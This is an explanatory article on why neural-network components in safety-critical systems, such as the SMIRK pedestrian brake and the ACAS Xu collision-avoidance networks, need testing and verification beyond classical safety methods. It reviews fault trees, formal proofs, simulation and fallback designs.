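# Why deep-learning components in safety-critical systems need more real-time testing and validation than classical methods

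## How conventional systems are shown to be safe, and what a learned component changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage, such as aircraft flight controls, railway signals, radiotherapy machines or car brakes. Engineers traditionally base their confidence in such a system on three methods. Process assurance controls and documents every step of development. Probabilistic safety analysis combines the failure rates of the parts to estimate how often the whole system fails dangerously. Model-based methods use an explicit mathematical model of the system and its surroundings to design or check the system.

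A deep neural network weakens all three because it is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. People often conclude that such a component needs more real-time testing and validation than conventional equipment. Whether it does depends on exactly what the older methods lose when applied to it. An automatic emergency brake for pedestrians is a useful example because it combines conventional and learned parts.

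*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an automatic brake that detects pedestrians, and includes its complete safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks whatever is ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time left before a collision. If that time falls below four seconds, a neural network processes the camera image. If the network detects a pedestrian and two further checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

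### The three classical methods, applied to a brake

Process assurance begins with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could hurt someone. The analysis for SMIRK listed two. The brake might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe but leaves the driver free to brake, or it might brake for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking and rate as possibly fatal and almost impossible for a driver to counteract. Car makers then grade each hazard. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes the grading scheme in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise from malfunctioning electronics. Exposure, controllability and severity together determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

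Engineers derive general written requirements from the hazards, then derive more detailed ones from those. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A more detailed requirement is that the radar code must raise an alert when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is under four seconds. A programmer can write that as a single comparison, and a reviewer can check the comparison against the requirement. A tester can try an object 39 metres away that closes at 10 metres per second, then one at 41 metres closing at the same speed. These two tests are strong evidence because anyone who reads the code can see that it has no special cases at other distances, such as 25 or 70 metres. The record that ties each requirement to its code and tests is called traceability. Verification checks that the product meets its specification,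 and validation checks that it is fit for its real purpose.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) says ISO 26262 rests on the premise that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software faults to an acceptable level. The paper counts 83 methods that engineers use to achieve that rigour under the standard, from coding guidelines to the derivation of test cases. These methods do not measure a failure rate.

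Engineers do calculate failure probabilities for hardware, which wears out. A fault tree starts from one dangerous event and works down to the part failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities, as long as these are small. If several must happen together, the analyst uses an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, as long as the failures are independent. The table shows a small fault tree for the car failing to brake when a pedestrian steps out. The numbers are invented for illustration, and each is the probability that the part is not working when it is needed.

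| Failure | Probability when needed |
|---|---|
| Radar out of order | 0.00002 |
| Camera out of order | 0.00003 |
| Computer out of order | 0.00001 |
| Both brake circuits out of order (0.001 × 0.001) | 0.000001 |
| Car does not brake (sum) | 0.000061 |

The result is about six failures in 100,000 emergencies. The tree also shows that a second, independent camera would halve the total, while a third brake circuit would barely change it. The most critical equipment must meet a far stricter target, which Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, give as roughly one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or one in some 114,000 years. They add that 99 per cent accuracy, considered excellent in general AI work, falls several orders of magnitude short of that target. They also distinguish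 random errors, such as a flipped bit in memory, from systematic ones, such as a designer's mistake. Fault trees handle random errors well.

The third method needs only school physics. A car at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes engage and a deceleration a, stops in a distance d = vt + v²/2a. At 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second), which is SMIRK's maximum, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a dry-road deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 29 metres. A stationary pedestrian four seconds ahead is 78 metres away, so the car stops in time. With half the deceleration, as on a wet road, the distance is 53 metres, which is still short enough. On ice, at 1 metre per second squared, it is nearly 200 metres, so the car would not stop in time. The formula covers every speed and surface, including combinations that no test driver has tried. Borg and colleagues used braking-distance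 calculations over a range of speeds to check their four-second threshold.

### Training, freezing and inference

The pedestrian detector in the same brake was developed differently, by training a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) makes the usual distinction between training and inference. In training, an algorithm feeds example images to the network, compares the output with the correct answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. In inference, the trained network receives new images and returns estimates.

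Borg and colleagues generated their examples in the simulator, using eight pedestrian figures, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. They used three figures for development and kept the other five for testing. They trained with ten passes through the training data, chose the confidence score above which a detection counts as a pedestrian, and froze the weights.

Whether a model is frozen determines what kind of safety argument is possible. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes learned systems, which are static in operation, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. A manufacturer can test a learned version, release it, record data in service and train a successor, as long as each successor goes through safety assurance again. A learning system has no fixed version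 to approve, and the FAA treats such systems as a research topic.

### Where the three methods give out

Process assurance needs a requirement, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partly specify a human category such as "pedestrian", and that examples are needed for the rest. SMIRK's requirements call for 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, misses in no more than 7 per cent of cases within 50 metres, and recognition whatever the person's size, appearance or upright pose. They specify how often the detector must be right, but leave what a pedestrian looks like to the training images. This is in keeping with the slogan "data is the new specification", which Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) repeat in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

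A training set used as a specification always leaves gaps, unlike a written rule, which covers every case that falls under it, seen or unseen. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, points out that no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs.

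SMIRK is a small, clean example because scripts place every object on its simulated road. Borg and colleagues found that the network could separate pedestrians from simple solid shapes only after they had added images of cylinders as background. Even then, on test data with new figures and new shapes, the detector produced 444 false detections in 105,588 images within 80 metres, most of them cones and spheres. No requirement specified that cones should be detected as pedestrians. A second network, which rejects images unlike the training data, removed all the shapes. But on the final verification data, it raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent.

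The same problem occurs with real images. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports on an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter type with a cone-shaped pylon under the rotor. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that treated background snow as evidence of a bear. In both cases, the training data led to unintended behaviour that no requirement specified.

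Learned components also break traceability. In a conventional design, each low-level requirement is linked to a higher one by an explanation that a reviewer can check. With a learned component, the FAA writes, "those links are broken", because the lowest level consists of weights used in simple arithmetic, which nobody can relate to the requirements above. Bensalem and colleagues add that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables, so test coverage measures borrowed from software may have little to do with the properties that matter.

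Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still applies when a component lacks a specification or a readable implementation, giving double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends. If engineers can read the implementation but have no specification, about half of each kind still applies. If they have a specification but cannot read the implementation, 26 per cent of the verification methods and 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply. A count of methods is a crude measure, and there is no score for a component with neither a specification nor a readable implementation, the case closest to a pedestrian detector. The second result is still useful because it shows that an unreadable implementation rules out most inspection but leaves nearly all testing methods usable, as long as someone can say what the right answer is.

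Fault trees have a different problem. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, show how to include a network in one. Let O(x) be the probability that input x occurs in operation, and let e(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The generalisation error is then G = Σ O(x)·e(x), summed over all possible inputs, and it equals the probability of failure on demand, the quantity in the table above. If this probability is one in a thousand, the chance that the car does not brake rises from 0.000061 to about 0.00106, and the network accounts for 94 per cent of it.

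Engineers usually guard against hardware failure by duplicating the weak part, which works because two cameras, for example, seldom break in the same minute. Duplicating a network doesn't protect against its errors, because both copies return the same wrong answer to the same image. Using two different networks works better, but their errors still aren't independent, since a hard input is likely to make both fail, as Zhao and colleagues note of redundant channels in general. SMIRK's test results show that such errors are far from random. On the verification images within 80 metres, the detector alone missed the pedestrian about 0.14 per cent of the time. If those misses were independent, roughly 3 of the 152,395 sequences of five successive images would contain two or more misses, but Borg and colleagues counted 201. The misses were concentrated in particular views, and the detector missed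 the pedestrian in 16 per cent of images where the person was only partly in the frame.

The term O(x) causes the other difficulty, because an error rate depends on the mix of inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, and the National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may leave out part of the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The data may come from a simulation that differs from reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a hospital with different patients adopts an image-reading system. Hardware failure rates also vary with conditions such as heat, but a designer can usually list those conditions and measure their effect. With images, the relevant condition may be one that nobody thought to list. The FAA has a similar concern about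 manual failure analysis, because a network's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

The contrast between conventional and learned components is clearest for model-based methods. The stopping distance depends on three quantities, whereas a SMIRK image has more than 360,000 pixels (752 × 480), and no compact formula determines which arrangements of them contain a person. Formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, can sometimes show that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter a network's output. The National Academies judge that these proofs cover very restricted classes of change and do not scale to large, deep networks. They conclude that "verification is forced to rely on testing", by which they mean tests that cover the operating domain, tests that estimate error rates, and tests that search for learned faults such as spurious correlations and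 weakness under distribution shift.

### Four meanings of "non-deterministic"

People often justify the extra testing by saying that neural networks are stochastic, or non-deterministic, and ordinary software is not. Those words can mean four different things here.

One source of randomness is training. The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different networks. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that some researchers make training deterministic to remove this randomness. It is absent from a frozen product but matters when a manufacturer retrains the network, because evidence about the old network does not automatically hold for the new one.

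A learned component also has statistical error across inputs. It gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, but over many images a certain share of its answers is wrong, and no simple rule identifies which. A joint study by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Zhao and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism. Repeating a test on the same image does not reduce this uncertainty, because only new inputs add information.

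A network's execution can also vary between runs. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of language models, explains that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order can depend on how busy the processor is, though engineers can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware and software. Timing varies too. SMIRK's detector typically took 22 milliseconds per image and at worst 52. Some models also draw random numbers on purpose during inference, as text generators commonly do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues from this that repeated tests cannot establish the behaviour of a network. The argument holds for models that sample their output, but a pedestrian detector does not sample.

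The last of the four, learning during use, is the most serious for an assessor because it changes the system after release, so the system in use is no longer the one that was tested.

For a frozen detector on fixed hardware, three of these are absent or controllable. The statistical error across inputs remains, even if nothing in the machine is random, because it reflects how little anyone knows about untried images.

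### What real-time testing includes

Computer engineers call a result "real-time" if it must arrive before a deadline. Real-time testing is a broader term that covers tests on the target hardware under its time limits, trial operation in real conditions, and monitoring during use.

Developers seldom train a network on the computer that will run it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that moving a network to an aircraft computer can alter its detections, because engineers merge layers or store weights with fewer digits. Speed, delay, execution errors and repeatability all need checking on the target hardware. SMIRK comfortably met its requirement of ten images a second, but it ran in a simulator, so its speed would need to be measured again on a car's own computer.

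Trial operation tests the whole system, whose behaviour is hard to predict from a detector's scores on single images. Borg and colleagues chose 25 simulated scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. The detector recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the person in two, both of which began with the pedestrian no more than 20 metres away. Image scores can also be too harsh, because they count a box drawn too tightly around a real pedestrian as a false detection, even though braking would be right. For the move from simulation to real conditions, Zhao and colleagues propose using evidence from development to establish some initial confidence in a bound on the failure probability, then strengthening that confidence through failure-free operation.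 Their calculation assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes.

Monitoring covers the period when that assumption may fail. The FAA places it within the continuing safety programme that every aircraft already has. According to the National Academies, earlier tests cannot replace monitoring because the validity of a learned component rests on assumptions about the new situations it will meet, and nobody can check those assumptions before deployment. In some designs, known as runtime assurance, a monitor that raises an alarm also hands control to a simpler, proven component.

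### The opposing view

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises the case against special treatment for learned components. If the code that runs the model is deterministic and no learning takes place in use, the weights completely determine the model's output for each input. Engineers can therefore analyse the model thoroughly before flight. The FAA also describes learned systems as "fixed and deterministic", and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* states that developers can build the inference software and hardware by traditional means. On this view, a trained network whose weights no longer change is ordinary, repeatable software with an unusually large number of constants. Conventional equipment also has systematic faults and has always gone through hardware tests, trials and monitoring in service.

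Much of this is correct, and it answers the argument from randomness. It is a weaker answer to the argument from untried inputs, because repeatability lets an engineer replay a failure but does not reveal the output for an image that nobody has tried. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* itself claims predictable behaviour only in a statistical sense. An engineer can work out the radar code's output for an untried input by reading the comparison, but there is no equivalent for the detector unless the possible inputs are few enough, or the network small enough, for a computer to check every input.

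The finding that verification must rely on testing also does not fully support the claim that deep-learning components need more real-time testing, because engineers can do a great deal of testing offline, with stored images on an office computer. Cases in which faults appeared only on the target hardware, at a new site or in service support the claim. It is weaker where engineers could determine a network's behaviour by computation beforehand, or where well-chosen recorded data would have revealed the same faults earlier and more cheaply.

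## Aircraft collision avoidance: a calculated table and the neural networks trained to replace it

Engineers can most easily determine a neural network's behaviour by computation when it has few inputs and they already know the right answers. Both conditions hold for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculated its decisions from an explicit mathematical model and stored them in a table. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory, so the same function exists in a classical and a learned form.

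ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems called ACAS X. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) traces the family to the weaknesses of TCAS, the equipment that large airliners carry today. TCAS and ACAS X are both the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control, and are most active in the final minute before a possible collision. TCAS extends the two flight paths in straight lines and applies a large set of if-then rules to the result. Engineers found the rules hard to change because a small alteration could affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells the pilot to climb or descend. ACAS Xu also advises left and right turns, and researchers have tried to replace its table for turns with neural networks.

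### How the table is calculated

The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. In ACAS Xu, the state consists of seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading |
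| ψ | Heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own | The aircraft's own speed |
| v_int | The intruder's speed |
| τ | Time until the two aircraft are at the same height |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

There are five possible actions, called advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). To calculate the probability of each next state, the designers assume that the intruder accelerates at random, following a bell curve, and that the pilot responds after a random delay. They also score each outcome, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, because needless alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust.

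Dynamic programming then finds the best advisory for every state by working backwards from the moment when no time is left. The score of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate penalty, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Because the program starts at the end, it already knows the scores of all the next states when it reaches an earlier one.

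A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a collision scores −1 and a turn −0.01. In state A, one second before closest approach, the probability of a collision is 0.3 if the aircraft flies straight and 0.05 if it turns. Flying straight scores −0.3 and turning scores −0.01 − 0.05 = −0.06, so the best action in A is to turn, and A is worth −0.06. In state B, one second earlier, flying straight leads to A with probability 0.5 and otherwise to safety, so it scores 0.5 × −0.06 = −0.03. Turning from B still leads to A with probability 0.4, because the intruder may turn the same way, so it scores −0.01 + 0.4 × −0.06 = −0.034. The best action in B is therefore to wait. Katz and colleagues show the same pattern in the climb-and-descend version, where the best policy delays an alert about an intruder at nearly the same height until it is clear whether the intruder will pass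 above or below.

Because sensors are imperfect, the computer cannot determine the exact state in flight. It weights a set of possible states, calculates each advisory's weighted average score across them, and selects the advisory with the best average.

The table is an almost purely model-based method, yet its developers still tested the system extensively in real conditions. Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X went through 15 months of tuning, in which engineers alternated between simulation and adjustment. For ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters and then operated the system across the United States for nine months, which showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed changes. Sensors, pilots and surrounding traffic are not part of the table, so a system that used a network instead would need the same flight tests, in addition to any extra work for the network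 itself.

### From one table to 45 networks

Published sizes for the table vary widely because they describe different versions. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) starts with the raw output of dynamic programming and removes states in regions where the scores change smoothly. This shrinks the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory an aircraft would need to hold the system and compares it with that of a current flight management computer.

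| Item | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw turn table from dynamic programming | Hundreds of gigabytes | Julian, Lopez and colleagues |
| Turn table after thinning | Over 2 gigabytes | Julian, Lopez and colleagues |
| Memory needed to install the system | At least 4 gigabytes | Christensen and colleagues |
| Memory of a current flight management computer | 512 megabytes | Christensen and colleagues |
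| Neural network trained on the thinned table | 2.4 megabytes | Julian, Lopez and colleagues |

A computer with more memory would solve the problem, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore aimed to fit the table on older equipment, for which they judged anything below 120 megabytes small enough. Conventional compression did not reach that size without changing some of the advisories. Julian, Lopez and colleagues used symmetries in the table to shrink it to 493 megabytes with almost no change in the advisories, but at 173 megabytes the best advisory differed in nearly 12 per cent of states. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes changed the best advisory in more than 6 per cent of states. The tables for climbing and descending were smaller, and ordinary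 compression was enough for them.

A tiny error in a network trained on the table can change which advisory it ranks first, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores. With the usual squared-error measure, the network reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Julian, Lopez and colleagues increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, and the share rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. Over all states, including the many where no turn is needed, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07 per cent, or about 2.5 million of the 120 million grid points.

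The network also took about 100 times as long as a table lookup. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen reduced the time by training several smaller networks, each for one part of the table. The set that became a standard test case has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and has six layers of 50 neurons, with about 13,300 weights. All 45 together have about 600,000 weights, as many as the single large network. Replacing the table with networks saves memory, and dividing the work among 45 of them saves time because only one small network runs at each step. These networks reproduce an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so their faults are not evidence about the system in the 2020 standard.

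Julian, Lopez and colleagues ran more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, weighted by how likely each was. The probability of a near collision, meaning an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the single network. The network also produced fewer alerts and fewer reversals. The researchers attribute the improvement to smoothness, since the table lookup jumped to the nearest grid point while the network accepted the exact values. They also warn that the simulated encounters were mostly near misses, so the lower alert rate might not hold in ordinary traffic.

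By this measure the network performed better than the table it copied. But the measure is an average over likely encounters, so it does not show what happens at the 2.5 million grid points where the two disagree, or at the unlimited number of inputs between grid points.

### Proving a property of one output

Verification tools for neural networks can determine whether any input in a given continuous region produces a forbidden output. One well-known property of the ACAS Xu networks is that they advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

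Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Once the tools fix which neurons are at zero, the remaining calculation is linear, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values. A network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero neurons, too many to check one by one. The tools therefore start with a rough estimate and split the problem only where the estimate is too loose.

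For example, suppose the output is y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their separate bounds shows only that y is at most 2. Splitting the range at zero proves the property, because in each half one term is zero and the other is at most 1.

According to Christensen and colleagues, Reluplex, the first solver of this kind for deep networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, although its running time grows exponentially with network size. The same networks are still used to compare tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists queries about them that took the competing tools between about 1 and 96 seconds.

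Some tools also calculate the probability that a network breaks a property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method that computes lower and upper limits on this probability. On ACAS Xu networks, the limits were mostly tighter than those from one existing tool, and another ran out of time on every case. Such a figure could serve as a failure probability in a fault tree if the assumed distribution of inputs matched real traffic and a single wrong output were the event that mattered.

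In an encounter that lasts a minute or more, safety usually depends on the whole sequence of advisories. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path, and the new position is the input for the next advisory a second later. A property of one output is called open-loop, and a property of the whole sequence is called closed-loop. A network can satisfy the open-loop property about an intruder straight ahead and still turn the aircraft left, then right, then left again until it collides with the intruder. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, define the closed-loop problem as whether the system can reach a state that violates a safety requirement from a given set of starting states. Solving it requires a model of how the aircraft move as well as the network.

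Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, took an intermediate approach. They first calculated the regions in which each advisory is safe, then used Reluplex to search for inputs at which a network gave an advisory outside its region, and found thousands. These networks reproduced a made-up policy, so the result is about the method more than about ACAS Xu.

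### Searching backwards from a collision

Earlier closed-loop work on the 45 networks covered only part of the problem. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021), for example, examined selected scenarios. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a proof for the whole operating range. This range included speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second (110 to 1,317 km/h) for the aircraft itself, any speed up to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder, and every direction and heading.

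To simplify the task, the analysis assumes ideal conditions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A real system must also cope with noise, delay and intruders that turn, so it should at least be safe when none of these occur.

One of the method's two main ideas is to round the state before it enters the network. Position, speed and heading can take infinitely many values, but rounding leaves a finite number, so a computer can run the network on each one. The arithmetic inside the network stays the same. No tool has to analyze the neurons, so the method works for a network of any size, and it avoids the small numerical errors that can invalidate some other proofs.

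The other idea is to begin with the collisions and work backwards. Most starting positions never lead to danger, so a forward search would spend most of its time on harmless flights. Bak and Tran count an encounter as a collision if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when no vertical separation remains. They divided all such situations into groups, using steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This gave 4 groups for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory, and 2 for whether the vertical separation is constant or shrinking:

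4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200.

For each group, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that was in force. It then runs the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set. It keeps the states for which a network would have issued that advisory, because they could lead to the collision, and discards the rest. It then repeats the process for the second before that.

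If the search runs out of earlier states, that group of collisions cannot happen. If it reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from normal flight to a collision. The program then replays the path with the original networks and unrounded values. If the collision disappears, rounding caused it, and the program tries again with finer steps.

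The attempted proof failed within about a minute, when the program found collisions in the rounded system. Replaying those cases with the original networks also produced collisions. In the most troubling case, a slow aircraft at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) had already moved clear of the path of a fast intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and there would have been no collision without the system. The network advised a right turn and kept advising right turns for 54 seconds, which brought the aircraft back to within 254 feet of the intruder.

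Other failures had different causes. In one encounter, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to escape. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range for such cases. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind, but as network inputs they are as far apart as possible. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same jump behind many errors in a simplified version of the system, and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which do not jump.

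Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table. The collision caused by limited range might occur with the table too, so their result shows that the networks are unsafe, but not that they are less safe than the table.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a 128-processor server and found no path to a collision. This is a proof of safety, but a narrow one:

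- It covers speeds of about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the program found another collision.
- It applies to the version with rounded inputs. The original networks receive unrounded values, and the proof does not extend to them.
- It checks for collisions once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at these speeds can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

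An operator could meet the second condition by building the rounding into the product. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a very large table, which they consider attractive for certification. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran also measured how well random simulation would have found the same failures. For each of two situations, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, each the size of the original evaluation, with starting positions, headings and speeds drawn uniformly from the operating range. With both aircraft in level flight at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With the vertical separation shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million, and most batches contained no collisions.

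The simulations also missed whole types of failure. In level flight, the colliding aircraft in the simulations averaged 133 feet per second, and none exceeded 452 in 150 million runs, but the backward search found a case at 882. When vertical separation was changing, the fastest case was 343 feet per second in simulation and 964 in the backward search. A developer relying on the simulations might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

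Simulation and proof, however, measure different things. Bak and Tran's simulated encounters were spread evenly over all conditions, so their rates are not accident rates. A simulation based on real traffic can estimate how much a system reduces overall risk. The backward search cannot do this, because it identifies possible collisions however unlikely they are, and only for intruders that fly straight. But an overall figure is not enough, because a system that prevents many more collisions than it causes can score well while still causing some, as the aircraft that turned back into the intruder's path shows.

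Katz and colleagues note that estimating a probability of one in a billion by plain random sampling takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces this number by choosing dangerous encounters more often and correcting for that in the result. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for the most likely ways the system could fail. Neither method covers every case, so finding no failures does not guarantee that the system is safe.

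All of this took place on ordinary computers well before any flight, so the additional work for the 45 networks was mainly offline computation. A few more flight tests would have been a poor substitute, because ACAS Xa's 279 scripted encounters are very few compared with one in 88,000, and safety rules would have kept a test pilot from flying the most dangerous encounters.

### Unsafe entries in a calculated table

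Formal analysis has also found faults in a table that came entirely from calculation. For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. For each advisory to climb or descend, they derived a formula for the region in which following it rules out a near collision, and proved the formula correct with a theorem prover. They then compared the formula with the table's advisory at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values.

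With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory was at 97.7 per cent of the points. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory was not provably safe but a different one would have been. With an immediate reaction, the share of such points was 2.4 per cent.

Many of these points may be harmless in practice. The analysis assumes that both aircraft keep flying straight and that the first advisory stays in force, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a second later. The analysis also ignores corrections the system adds in flight, such as those near the ground. But some faults were real. In one case the aircraft was about to climb safely past the intruder's height, but the table's advisory was not to climb, which led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The developers found that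 a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of the time until the two aircraft would meet horizontally, and they began to improve that part of the system.

The 2.3 per cent measures advisories outside a proven safe region, so it is not comparable with the 2.07 per cent of states in which the first network differed from its table, which may itself be wrong. But some of the problems attributed to neural networks began with the table. The analysis shows that an explicit model does not guarantee safe decisions. The model simplifies how aircraft move, the grid is coarse, and the scoring deliberately gives up some safety to reduce alerts. Jeannin and colleagues add that conventional tests that follow every path through a program are "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X, because its main decisions come from data.

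Once someone has found a fault, it is still easier to correct in the table. The developers could trace the bad advisory to a specific estimate and correct it. For the network that switched from left to right, Bak and Tran could name only a likely cause, and fixing it would mean training new networks and checking them all again.

### A network with part of the table as a fallback

If the table is the accepted standard, a network can be wrong in places, as long as those places are known. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) applies this idea in a hybrid design, in which the networks supply most of the advisories and a small piece of the original table supplies the rest.

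They divided the possible inputs into boxes whose edges are the grid values of the table. For each box, they compared the advisories the table gives there with all the advisories the network could give for any input inside it. The network passes in a box if the table also gives every advisory the network could give there. A fast tool using rough estimates settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours for the others, which were mostly where the system advises a turn.

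The safety net stores the boxes that failed, along with the table's entries for them. In flight, a small program checks whether the current state lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the advisory comes from the table, and otherwise it comes from the network. The safety net took up less than one megabyte in every version, so the design keeps nearly all of the memory savings. Unlike with most fallback designs, engineers know before the flight exactly when the fallback will take over, and the system needs no monitor to detect when the network looks unreliable.

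The guarantee depends on strict assumptions. Damour and colleagues fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414 (about 480 and 454 km/h), and considered only aircraft at the same height. That left three variables and 304,000 boxes. With variable speeds, there would be five variables and nearly 37 billion boxes. They argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time. But many of the collisions Bak and Tran found occurred when a slow aircraft met a very fast intruder, which the fixed speeds exclude.

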